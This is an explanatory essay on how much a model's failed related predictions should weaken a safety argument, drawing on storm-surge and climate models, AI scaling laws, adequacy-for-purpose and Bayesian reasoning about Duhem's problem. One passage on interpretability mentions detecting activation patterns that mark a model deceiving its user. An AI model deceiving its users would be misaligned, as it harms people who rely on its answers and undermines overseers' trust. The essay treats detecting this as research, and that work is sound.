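# How far to trust a safety argument when its underlying model gets related predictions wrong

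## What is the problem, and what counts as a neighbouring prediction?

Safety arguments usually rest on a model, such as an equation, a computer simulation, or a theory of how a machine or natural system behaves. Engineers, regulators and scientists use these models to predict what would happen in situations that are too risky to test. Most of the models also make predictions that people can check, and some of those turn out wrong. How much such an error should lower confidence in the safety conclusion is a question for the philosophy of science. It has come up in long disputes over climate models, and more recently in work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

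Suppose a coastal town has a hospital behind a sea wall that stands five metres above normal sea level. The town's engineers run a computer model of storm surges, which are temporary rises in sea level caused by strong winds and low air pressure. For the worst storm they plan for, the model predicts a surge of 4.2 metres, so they advise the town that the hospital is safe. That winter, during a milder storm, a gauge in a river mouth a few kilometres away records a surge of 2.6 metres, when the model had predicted 2.0.

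The evidence about the wall is only indirect. The water in the river mouth rose 30% higher than predicted, and the same proportional error in the great storm would mean a surge of about 5.5 metres, which would go over the wall. But the river mouth is a narrow funnel in which water piles up. If the engineers made the funnel too wide in their model, the mistake may have no bearing on the open coast where the hospital stands. The town has to decide how worried to be before it knows whether the error also affects the prediction for the coast.

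The engineers' advice, written out with its reasons, is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions, and lists four components. For the town, the objective is a dry hospital in the worst storm the engineers plan for, and the argument runs from the predicted surge to the height of the wall. The evidence includes the model's output and the gauge records, and the scope is this wall at today's sea level. Whoever makes the case bears the burden of proof, because the system is assumed to be unsafe until shown otherwise.

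In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They complain that writers on AI have adopted the name but omitted much of the method. Safety engineers start the case when development starts and keep revising it until the system is retired, whereas much of the AI work concentrates on the decision to release. The difference matters here because people who keep a safety case up to date have to take a position on every failed prediction.

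The underlying model of a safety case is the theory, equation, simulation or explanation from which someone draws the safety conclusion. In the town's case, it is the surge simulation. The target prediction is the one the safety conclusion depends on, here 4.2 metres at the wall. A neighbouring prediction is another prediction from the same model, about a related quantity or the same quantity under other conditions. The prediction of 2.0 metres in the river mouth is an example.

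### Three kinds of neighbour

Some neighbouring predictions are about a different quantity in the same system. The surge model also predicts how fast the current runs past the wall, and it could get that wrong but still get the water height right. Others are about the same quantity under different conditions, such as the water height in a weaker storm or at another point on the coast. The river-mouth failure is of this kind. Others are intermediate steps, which the model computes to reach the target prediction. If the simulation first calculates the wind over the sea and then uses it to calculate the water height, wind speed is an intermediate step.

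A model that gets the wind wrong can still predict the right height if a second error happens to cancel the first. So an error in an intermediate step isn't always the most damaging kind, even though the target prediction is derived from that step. An error in the predicted current may be harmless, or it may come from a bad map of the seabed, which the height also depends on. Knowing which kind of prediction failed helps the engineers decide where to look, but it doesn't settle how much the failure matters.

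### Why neighbours are often the only evidence

Testing the target prediction directly would be better, but this is seldom possible for safety conclusions. One reason is that the events they concern can be very rare. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the AI system has a chance of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose the yearly chance is *p* and each year is independent. The chance of no such event in *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). To rule out *p* = 10⁻⁷ at the usual 5% level, *pn* must reach about 3, which would take about 30 million years without an event.

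Even where the event is less rare, the test may be the harm that the safety case is meant to rule out. The town could test its wall against the great storm only by waiting for the storm, and if the wall failed, the hospital would flood. In other cases the target lies in the future. Climate scientists issue projections for 2081 to 2100, but reliable global observations for judging their models cover only about a century, as the philosopher of science Wendy Parker points out in *Climate Science* (2024). The AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch also depends on the future, on a shorter timescale. It allows for a year of expected improvements to the system after release. The improved system does not yet exist, so the evidence includes an extrapolation of trends.

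So people test the predictions they can. Aircraft engineers, for example, study the effect of bird strikes on propellers. Feakins and colleagues, who give this example, add that such tests are one step among many and that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development. Surge modellers compare their output with ordinary storms. If a success on one of these neighbouring predictions gives some support to the target prediction, a failure must take some away, but how much is an open question.

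A model's success or failure on neighbouring predictions need not be a good guide to whether the prediction behind the safety argument is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* notes that it can be hard to know what kind of fit with past data would count as evidence for a prediction about the future, because simplified parts of a model may perform differently once conditions change.

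### Climate models, scaling laws and interpretability claims

The longest public argument over neighbouring predictions concerns climate models. The large ones are computer programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land surface and ice together. As Parker describes, the program divides the atmosphere into boxes on the order of 100 kilometres across. For each box, it solves equations from fluid dynamics and thermodynamics to calculate the temperature, pressure and wind a short time later, and it repeats this until it has covered decades or centuries. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers use formulas to estimate their effect from the average conditions in the box, which they call parameterisation.

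Those formulas contain numbers that neither theory nor observation determines precisely, and tuning means adjusting them until the model's output matches known data. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017), Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres, and 22 reported tuning their models. One number they adjust is the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, the simulated planet has less ice cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight and also loses more heat to space. A change of one watt per square metre in the global energy balance, only about 5% of the net cooling effect of clouds, typically shifts the simulated surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Hourdin and colleagues acknowledge that modellers who tune also compensate, knowingly or not, for faults in the model itself. A tuned model can therefore get the global temperature right but the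 clouds wrong, and a check on the temperature alone would miss this error in an intermediate step.

Scaling laws are much simpler objects. A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts an AI model's performance from its size, its data or its computing power. Researchers train a series of small models, measure each one, fit a curve and extend it to a larger model that they have not yet built. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the name to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and gives the form now in widest use, written here with capital letters for three of the constants:

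L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other four constants determine how fast the rest shrinks as they grow.

Researchers often estimate these five constants from a few dozen data points, so different values can fit almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two curves that fit an artificial data set with errors within 1% of the lowest possible. When the curves were extended to 300 times the training range, their predictions of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of about 75.

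Safety cases are also rarely about loss. They are more likely to concern an ability, such as breaking into computer systems, and abilities don't always improve steadily as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18. Results on one test of everyday reasoning followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. These findings fit the kinds of neighbour above, since a method that forecasts loss well may forecast an ability badly (another quantity), and a curve that holds in one laboratory may not hold in another (other conditions).

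An interpretability claim is a claim about what an AI model represents or computes internally, based on examining its weights (the numbers that training fixes) or its activations (the numbers the network produces as it processes a particular input). A researcher might claim that a certain pattern of activations marks the answers in which a model deceives its user. Others can then check in the laboratory whether the pattern turns up in deceptive answers on new subjects, whether it is absent from honest mistakes, and whether suppressing it changes what the model does, as the claim predicts. These predictions are neighbours of the one a safety case would need, that the pattern will show up in some future situation where deception does real damage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies evidence that explains a model's behaviour as "mechanistic",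 separately from the results of behavioural tests. Mechanistic evidence may become more important. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers of more dangerous systems will no longer be able to argue that a system is incapable of catastrophe, and may have to argue that it will not use the capabilities it has.

### Three answers

Some people think a failed neighbouring prediction discredits the model. The atmospheric scientist John Christy came close to this view in his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of John R. Christy*, 2017). He compared 102 runs of climate models with measurements of the tropical atmosphere from the surface to about 50,000 feet. Between 1979 and 2016, the models showed average warming of 0.274 °C per decade, while the observations showed 0.113 °C. He argued that a claim that fails its test must be rejected or modified, and he called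 the models' average "inappropriate for use in predicting future changes in the climate". Christy had good reason to choose this layer, because greenhouse theory predicts clear and rapid warming there. But he extended his conclusion from this one quantity to the models' predictions of future climate in general.

A strict rule is attractive because it leaves no room for excuses. Parker, who defends the main findings of climate science, warns that researchers with many uncertain causes to choose from can explain nearly any result after the fact, and so may fail to recognise a real challenge. But a prediction can also fail for reasons outside the theory under test. From about 1998 to 2013 the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than many models had projected, and some critics concluded that greenhouse gases were not the main cause of warming. Parker reports that the mismatch largely disappeared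 once researchers entered the actual volcanic activity, solar output and emissions into the models and allowed for a natural swing in the Pacific Ocean.

A conclusion may also have support from outside the model. Replying to a newspaper article that attacked climate models, a scientist argued on the fact-checking site Science Feedback that the warming effect of carbon dioxide would be clear even if no such models existed, though its size would be less certain. The town's engineers, by contrast, have no reason other than the surge model for calling the hospital safe.

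The opposite answer, that only the target prediction counts because nobody built the wall to protect the river mouth, has a practical defect in a safety case. Nobody can see whether the target prediction is right until the great storm arrives, so until then anyone who ignores the other predictions has nothing to check the model against. The answer draws its appeal from a point made in Parker (2020), *Model Evaluation*, that a model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. Parker imagines a scientist who uses a climate model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and gets the right answer, although similar use of the model would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. Parker does not infer that the other failures are irrelevant. Besides success in a single use, she defines a more demanding standard, under which the model must be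 very likely to succeed across a whole type of use.

Many writers on climate take a position between these, holding that the damage depends on what the failed prediction and the target share. The economist Ross McKitrick (2018), who worked with Christy on a later test of the tropical atmosphere, writes that modellers could repair or remove a component that simulates Amazon rainfall badly and still have the same type of model. He considers a failure in the hypothesis that produces the warming more serious, and he argues that tropical air temperatures test that hypothesis. Climate scientists who reject his conclusion use similar reasoning. Parker describes a method called "emergent constraints", in which researchers look for a measurable feature of today's climate that depends on the same physical processes as the future change, and give less weight to models that get this feature wrong. *When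 is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that in a recent round of model comparisons, scientists marked down or excluded some models when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

People who agree on the rule still disagree about what is shared, and finding out can be hard. It is sometimes easy, as in a study of old climate models described on RealClimate, a blog about climate science. The study judged the models partly on the relation between warming and carbon dioxide, because some modellers had assumed far too much carbon dioxide by 2020 and would have projected the wrong warming even with perfect physics. Finding out is much harder inside a large simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg that modellers adjust each part of a climate model to compensate for limitations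 in the others, so they often cannot trace a bad result to any one part. The town's engineers may have an easier task, because they can survey the river mouth and check whether its true shape accounts for the missing 0.6 metres. If it does not, the hospital depends on a model with an error they cannot locate.

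## What does it mean for a model to be adequate for a purpose?

In the early 1990s, American agencies were using computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry to judge a proposed store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Reports on such models often called them "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, objected that nobody can verify such a model, because verifying something means showing that it is true. Mathematicians can do that for a proof, since its symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside the proof can interfere. But a groundwater model depends on assumptions that hold only roughly and on quantities, such as how easily water passes through each body of rock, that geologists know only for some places.

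Agreement with observations doesn't prove that a model is true, because a false model can also give a true prediction. Similarly, if a man says he will stay at home when it rains, a visitor who finds him at home can't conclude that it is raining. Two different models may produce the same output, and two wrong assumptions within one model may cancel each other, often without anyone being able to tell. According to Oreskes and colleagues, observations can only partially confirm a model. Each match makes it more probable that the ideas behind the model are sound, and matches of many different kinds raise that probability more than repeated matches of one kind. They also cite a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with later events, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

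A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the main idea or in any of the additional assumptions and input values needed to run the model.

### Testing a claim about the model

Parker thinks that even "confirmed" is the wrong word. She developed the point in reply to another philosopher, Elisabeth Lloyd, who wrote the first half of *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009). Lloyd argues that a climate model gains support each time it matches observations, and that matches on two independent quantities support it more strongly than either does alone. She thinks the second match adds information because researchers who compared many climate models found that accuracy on one variable usually did not bring equal accuracy on another.

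Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, answered that such matches may support the claim that a model is good enough for a particular job, but they don't support the model itself. Her later article on model evaluation explains why. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, since they have simplified it on purpose. A climate model may divide the atmosphere into boxes 100 kilometres across, for example, and no amount of data will make it more likely that the atmosphere consists of such boxes. People who believe that the data have confirmed the model itself may also trust it on other questions, where its simplifications cause errors.

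The title of a conference paper by Parker (2017), *Let’s not confirm (or falsify) our models*, indicates that the same reasoning applies to failures. Readings from the gauge in the river mouth cannot refute the town's surge model, because nobody believed the model was true in every respect. They can only count against a claim about what the model is good enough for, and the engineers have to state that claim before anyone can say how much the readings weaken it.

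### Two definitions

Parker defines two standards of adequacy. A model is adequate for a purpose in one instance of use if and only if the person who uses it in that instance achieves the purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if and only if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

If the great storm comes and the water stays below the top of the wall, the surge model was adequate in that instance, even if the engineers were lucky. But the engineers have to advise the hospital before the storm, so their safety case needs the claim about a type of use. Parker thinks a model could hardly meet this standard by luck if the type of use covers more than a few possible cases. She leaves open how likely "very likely" is, because that depends on how important the purpose is. For a hospital, the engineers should presumably require a high probability.

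One of her examples is a model of storm surges. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to predict correctly whether the water at certain places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The town's engineers also need a yes-or-no answer about whether the surge will exceed five metres. Their model predicts 4.2 metres, so it could be 16% too low and still give the right answer. If they wanted the height to within ten centimetres, perhaps to choose which doors to sandbag, the same model might be useless.

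Adequacy in Parker's sense depends on how well the model suits five things jointly: the target it represents, the user, the method of use, the background circumstances and the goal. For the town, these are the open coast at the hospital, the engineers, their procedure for estimating the storm's wind and pressure, conditions such as today's sea level, and answering the yes-or-no question about the wall. A change in any of them can make an adequate model inadequate. Parker mentions a model whose simplifications amplify the errors its users commonly make when estimating the starting conditions. With a better method of estimating those conditions, the same model might predict well.

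So a prediction can fail even when nothing in the model needs changing, for example if the engineers gave it poor wind data for the winter storm. Raw output that is plainly wrong can also be part of a good forecast, because weather forecasters routinely correct their models' output for known biases. An accurate model can be inadequate because its users are careless. Parker answers the objection that this is unfair by saying that the judgement applies only to that use, and that scientists often want to know whether a model will work in the way they will actually use it. A safety case has to answer that question, because the hospital is protected only by the advice the engineers actually give.

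### How to look for evidence

Evaluators can sometimes judge whether a model is adequate by examining how it was built, without running it. For example, a climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab cannot show how ocean currents will change. In other cases, evaluators test components separately. Engineers in some fields set a standard in advance, such as requiring a component's output to stay within 5% of the observed value.

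The most direct test of adequacy is to try the model on a sample of the uses that matter. To find out whether a model can forecast the output of a group of wind turbines, evaluators can compare its forecasts with the power the turbines generate. How much this shows depends on the size of the sample and on whether its cases were unusually easy. When evaluators can't or don't want to run such a test, they use indirect ones. To assess a model of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident, they may check how well it simulates the spread of other materials elsewhere. If the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result gives only weak support for using the model there.

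For the hospital, the river-mouth gauge is an indirect test. Parker describes a Dutch study that relied on such tests to evaluate a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. The researchers could not test the model directly because at most one of their climate scenarios will come about. They checked, among other things, whether one component had correctly placed past lake levels above or below the thresholds for serious damage, and whether changes to the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. The results were satisfactory and the researchers declared the model adequate, but Parker points out that they did not explain why those results together were enough.

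### Small errors or cancelling errors

A storm surge model that gets the wind wrong can still predict the right surge height if a second error cancels the first. Parker observes that evaluators can't say how well an intermediate result should fit the observations unless they assume either that the errors cancel in this way or that they are all small. This makes a failed related prediction harder to interpret than it first appears.

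Suppose, for simplicity, that the town's model multiplies the outputs of two components. One calculates how hard the wind pushes on the sea, and the other calculates how many metres the water rises per unit of push. For the great storm, the model gives a push of 10 units and a rise of 0.42 metres per unit, which makes 4.2 metres. Suppose also that an offshore buoy shows the model underestimated the push in the winter storm by 20%.

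If the engineers believed that the model worked because both components were nearly right, this is a serious failure. If the model also gives only 0.8 of the true push in the great storm, and the second component is correct, the true surge would be 4.2 ÷ 0.8 = 5.25 metres, which is above the wall. But if they had reason to think that the second component made the water rise 25% too much for each unit of push, the buoy reading is what they expected, because the errors cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). They would instead have been surprised if the buoy had shown the push to be correct, since the model would then have been predicting surges that were too high.

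The cancellation may also fail when it is most needed. For example, the first component might smooth out the centre of a storm, and so underestimate the push by 20% in ordinary storms but by 35% in a severe one. The product would then be 0.65 × 1.25, or about 0.81, and the true surge would be 5.2 metres.

| What is wrong with the model | Error in the push during the great storm | Error in the rise per unit of push | True surge when the model gives 4.2 m |
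|---|---|---|---|
| The wind component only | 20% too low | none | 5.25 m |
| Both components, with errors that always cancel | 20% too low | 25% too high | 4.2 m |
| Both components, with errors that cancel only in ordinary storms | 35% too low | 25% too high | 5.2 m |

The buoy's reading fits all three rows. A gauge on the open coast would help, because if only the wind component were wrong, the water there would also have risen 25% higher than predicted in the winter storm. The reading at the river mouth is some evidence for this, since a push that was 20% too low would turn a true surge of 2.5 metres into a predicted 2.0, and the gauge recorded 2.6, which is close to 2.5. If the errors cancel, the engineers need another explanation for that reading, such as the shape of the funnel. No record of water heights in ordinary storms, however long, can separate the second row from the third.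 To do that, the engineers would have to find out how the error in the push changes as storms get stronger.

Something similar has happened with real models. Lloyd and Parker describe a 2007 study in which Jeffrey Kiehl compared 11 climate models. The models differed by up to a factor of three in the net cooling from fine particles called aerosols, and by a factor of two in how strongly temperature responds to a change in the energy balance. Yet all of them simulated twentieth-century warming well.

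Two invented climate models can give the same past warming but predict different future warming. In both, greenhouse gases have added 2 watts per square metre. In model A, aerosols offset 0.4 watts and the temperature rises by 0.5 °C for each remaining watt. In model B, aerosols offset 1.2 watts and the temperature rises by 1 °C per remaining watt. Both give a past warming of 0.8 °C. If greenhouse gases later add a total of 5 watts and the aerosols stay the same, model A predicts 2.3 °C of total warming and model B predicts 3.8 °C.

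Kiehl did not think the differences he found disqualified the models from projecting future climate, since greenhouse gases should greatly outweigh the other influences. This is less reassuring about the response to each watt than about the aerosols, because as aerosols matter less, there is less to offset a response that is too strong or too weak. Lloyd's more limited conclusion, that the models' shared success supports a warming effect of greenhouse gases, avoids this difficulty.

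Because errors can cancel, correcting one of them may not improve a model's results. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, note that a crude or even incorrect account of a process inside clouds can work well within a larger model, and that a better account may not help. The most useful value for an adjustable parameter may differ from the true value, if there is one, because it makes up for an error elsewhere. It may also depend on the model's purpose, since different errors matter for different purposes.

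### Why a good fit is not enough

Most evaluations of climate models concentrate on fit. In *Building confidence in climate model projections*, Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) use "fit" to mean both agreement with observations and agreement with other models. They find that fit alone is little help in judging whether a model is adequate for projecting the future climate. Kiehl's comparison helps to explain why. The models he compared matched observations of the past climate, and one another, but differed on its causes.

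Knutti (2017) argues that it is easy to measure how far a model's rainfall differs from observed rainfall, but that scientists do not know or agree on how to turn that difference into a measure of how good the model's projections are. Knutti also reports in slides that, across climate models, there is little correlation between the present-day temperature they simulate and the warming they project. Someone who ranked the models by how well they reproduced today's temperature would therefore learn little about which projection to believe.

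Baumberger and colleagues want modellers to support their models with background knowledge as well as fit, and to state that knowledge explicitly. In the town's case, this would include physical reasons for expecting each component to behave in a great storm as it does in an ordinary one. Such reasons could distinguish between the last two rows of the table, which the gauges cannot do. They think that even fit and background knowledge together do not strictly guarantee adequacy, but give reasons for it that further information can strengthen, as in a court case built on circumstantial evidence.

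### Can anyone establish adequacy?

Some philosophers doubt that this standard is very useful, because scientists can rarely show that a model meets it. Joel Katzav made this objection in 2014 about long-term climate projections. According to Parker, he proposed asking instead whether a model's results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly that we have no good reason to think they could not happen. Parker replies that this is still a judgement of adequacy, but for an easier purpose. A model may be good enough to reveal what might happen even if nobody can show that it predicts future warming to within a given error. Where scientists are unsure even of that, she attributes their uncertainty to the state of the evidence rather than to a flaw in the concept of adequacy.

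Her reply works better for climate science than for a safety case. Learning that a surge of 4.2 metres is possible doesn't help the town, because the hospital is safe only if a surge above five metres is very unlikely. If Katzav is right that a particular model shows only what is possible, its users could learn from a credible simulated surge of 5.5 metres that the hospital is in danger, but they could not rest a safety argument on the model alone. Philosophers still disagree about how widely his view applies. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* allows that using possibilities may sometimes be preferable but denies that they can replace probabilities in general. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, defends the case for possibilities against such criticism.

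Lenhard and Winsberg's doubts about tracing errors raise a different objection to the table's method, which depended on assigning errors to components. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), they call this extremely difficult or even impossible for complex climate models. O'Loughlin (2023) sets out their reasons in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The components of a climate model interact continually while it runs, so they produce the output jointly. Programmers also add inelegant fixes that suit the model at the time, and later components come to depend on them. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) adds that such techniques are to some extent inevitable in building complex simulations.

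O'Loughlin answers with cases in which scientists did trace errors. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 models whose results implied that, at some latitudes, the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with figures from observations. The implied flow in the southern hemisphere was then in the right direction. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, scientists ran a single model nearly 300 times to learn why new emissions data made its surface too warm, and they also traced the problem to clouds. O'Loughlin suspects that Lenhard and Winsberg mistook the difficulty of comparing dozens of models, built by separate groups, for a difficulty in understanding any one of them.

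These cases show that researchers can trace errors, but not that they can do so reliably. In another study that O'Loughlin describes, researchers compared four models descended from the same code, three of which used the same formula for rising moist air. Other differences between the models affected the pattern of errors more than this formula did, although one might have expected the formula to matter most. Besides identifying the faulty component, the town's engineers would need to know the size of both errors and have some assurance that the errors would still cancel in a stronger storm. The researchers in these examples set out to learn much less than that.

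The statistician Leonard Smith rejects the advice, sometimes given to decision-makers, to use the best available model whatever its faults. In *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?*, he accepts that climate models have scientific value but calls the claim that the best one's numbers are always useful "difficult to justify if not irrational". In *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015) are similarly cautious about a British project that issued detailed projections up to 2100, because all current climate models share systematic errors. Their warning is compatible with Parker's view, since the best of several models may still be inadequate. It also implies that when a model gets a neighbouring prediction wrong, the lack of a better model is not enough reason to keep relying on it. The engineers may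 have to tell the town that no model can yet support their advice.

### When adequacy becomes an excuse

People can also use the phrase "adequate for this purpose" to defend a bad model. At Yucca Mountain, scientists working on the waste store proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case showing compliance with federal regulations. They thought that testing models in areas irrelevant to compliance wasted resources, and warned that such tests could lead people to reject adequate models needlessly. Oreskes and colleagues conceded that this may sometimes happen. But they asked whether the regulations themselves were adequate, and argued that a failure in another area can be a legitimate reason to doubt how a model represents physical or chemical processes.

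Oreskes and colleagues had a similar worry about a proposal by the hydrologist C. F. Tsang. Tsang suggested that if data are too uncertain for a model to meet a standard of performance, one has to change the standard to something "more plausible yet still acceptable". Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. The town's engineers could similarly keep narrowing their model's purpose. After the reading in the river mouth, they might explain that they never meant the model for river mouths. After a bad reading on the open coast, they might add that they meant it only for very large storms. Each restriction may be reasonable, but eventually the purpose covers a single prediction that nobody can test, and Parker's argument that success is unlikely to be luck no longer applies.

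Anyone can also defend a faulty component by claiming that another fault cancels its error. The claim deserves attention only if the person making it identifies the other fault, estimates its size and names a measurement that would reveal it. The engineers would have to predict that the water component gives 25% too much rise for each unit of push, and then check.

O'Loughlin recommends that climate scientists write down the errors they expect before they analyse a model's output. He suggests predicting that a certain component will cause a certain bias, which should appear in models that contain the component and be absent from others. People who prepare a safety case could do the same for related predictions. They would record the model's purpose, the largest error acceptable for that purpose, the circumstances in which the model should work, how they think it works, and which failures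 would make them withdraw the claim.

After a failure, the engineers may still decide that the model is good enough, but only for an easier purpose. Parker allows this in replying to Katzav, but the engineers must then give up any conclusion that depended on the harder purpose. If they can no longer rely on the model to predict whether the surge will pass five metres, they cannot keep calling the hospital safe because the model is still useful for planning evacuation routes.

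If the engineers had written before the winter that their model could not represent narrow river mouths, the reading of 2.6 metres would have done little to weaken their case. If they say so only afterwards, they may still be right, but the town has good reason to ask for the survey of the river mouth before accepting the explanation.

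## How much should one failed prediction lower the probability of another?

The town's engineers may have to advise the hospital before anyone can survey the river mouth. They don't know why the water there rose 2.6 metres when their model predicted 2.0, but they can use probability theory to estimate how much the error should worry them. The calculation centres on a shared assumption, one that both the target prediction and the failed neighbouring prediction need. Here, the shared assumption might be that the model correctly calculates how hard a storm's wind pushes on the sea.

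Suppose that before the winter the engineers give this assumption a 0.9 chance of being sound. If it is sound, the model has a 0.95 chance of predicting the river mouth correctly, and the safety conclusion (that the great storm will stay below five metres) has a 0.99 chance of being true. If the assumption is unsound, those chances fall to 0.3 and 0.6. The numbers are invented. Before any reading comes in, the chance that the safety conclusion is false is

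0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, or 4.9%.

Then the river-mouth prediction fails. Before the test, the probability that the assumption was sound and the prediction would fail was 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that the assumption was unsound and the prediction would fail was 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the assumption is unsound is now 0.07 ÷ (0.045 + 0.07), or 0.61. The probability that the safety conclusion is false has therefore risen from 4.9% to 0.39 × 0.01 + 0.61 × 0.4, or about 25%. A correct prediction would have lowered it only to 2.3%, because the engineers already expected one.

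Now suppose the river-mouth prediction also depends on a shaky assumption of its own, about the width of the funnel. Even if the model has the wind right, it now has only a 0.7 chance of getting the river mouth right. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that the shared assumption is sound and the prediction fails is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A failed prediction therefore raises the probability that the shared assumption is unsound to only 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27), or 0.21, and the chance that the safety conclusion is false to only about 9%.

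The gauge reading is the same in both calculations, but it is weaker evidence against the shared assumption when the funnel is doubtful. Without the doubtful funnel, a failure is 14 times as likely when the assumption is unsound as when it is sound (0.7 against 0.05). With the funnel, it is only 2.3 times as likely (0.7 against 0.3), because the funnel is another good explanation for the failure.

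The result also depends on how much the conclusion relies on the shared assumption. If the wall were seven metres high, the hospital's chance of flooding might be 0.1% if the assumption is sound and 2% if it is unsound. The failed prediction that raised the chance of flooding to 25% would then raise it to only 1.3%.

### When the outcomes are linked in other ways

The last step of the calculation treated the two outcomes as independent once we know whether the shared assumption is true. If the engineers knew whether the model has the wind right, they would learn nothing more about the hospital from the river-mouth reading.

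This is often wrong, because an assumption can be slightly unsound or badly unsound. Suppose the two are equally likely. If the assumption is badly unsound, the river-mouth prediction always fails and the safety conclusion is false with probability 0.7. If it is slightly unsound, the prediction fails with probability 0.4 and the conclusion is false with probability 0.1. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.4, as in the original calculation. But a failure now suggests that the assumption is badly unsound, so the chance that the safety conclusion is false rises to 33% instead of 25%.

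Errors can also cancel, as in the example of the two components, and then one failure makes the other less likely. If the engineers don't know how the outcomes are linked, they can say only that the probability of the hospital flooding, given that the river-mouth prediction failed, is between 9% and 43%. It is highest if everything that would flood the hospital would also make the river-mouth prediction fail (0.049 ÷ 0.115). It can't be lower than 9% because, when the assumption is unsound, the two failures have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. These add up to 1.1, so both failures must occur in at least a tenth of those cases (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.115).

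| What the river-mouth prediction needs | Danger before the reading | After a failure, if independent | After a failure, if the link is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared assumption only | 4.9% | 25% | 9% to 43% |
| The shared assumption and a shaky one of its own | 4.9% | 9% | 3% to 14% |

The lowest figure in the table, 3%, is below the original 4.9%, so a failed prediction can in principle be reassuring. For example, it might confirm an error that the engineers were relying on to cancel out another one.

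### Which assumption is to blame?

The engineers cannot tell from the gauge which assumption failed. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. An experiment can reveal an error somewhere among the propositions behind a prediction, but, as Duhem wrote, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

Some philosophers think scientists can use Bayes's theorem to decide which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) discusses a nineteenth-century puzzle about the moon, which seemed to be slowly speeding up. Laplace thought he had derived this from Newton's theory, but Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the observations turned out to conflict with the theory. Astronomers kept the theory and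 gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

Dorling gives Newton's theory an initial probability of 0.9 and the additional assumption 0.6. After the conflict, the theory falls only to 0.897, while the assumption falls to 0.003. The theory falls so little because few rival theories would have predicted an effect of this kind. Dorling estimates their share at about 2%, weighted by how plausible scientists found each rival. He gets a similar result when he starts with the theory at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9. The theory then falls to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.067, so the less probable of the two doesn't always fall the most. Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories could easily explain rising living standards, so the failure greatly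 lowered the probability of Marx's theory.

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects that a scientist who swapped the probabilities of the theory and the additional assumption would use the same arithmetic to blame the theory instead. The calculation shows what someone with particular starting beliefs should conclude, but Duhem's problem was to find out which proposition is actually wrong. Mayo also doubts that anyone could justify the initial 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for every other theory, including those nobody has thought of.

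She proposes that scientists test the main theory and the additional assumption separately. A test of a claim is severe if it would very probably have exposed an error in the claim had there been one. On her account, scientists should blame the main theory only after the additional assumption has passed a severe test, and should blame the additional assumption only if they have positive evidence that it is false. Until one of these conditions is met, the question remains open, so she thinks the conflict alone does not justify Dorling's 0.003.

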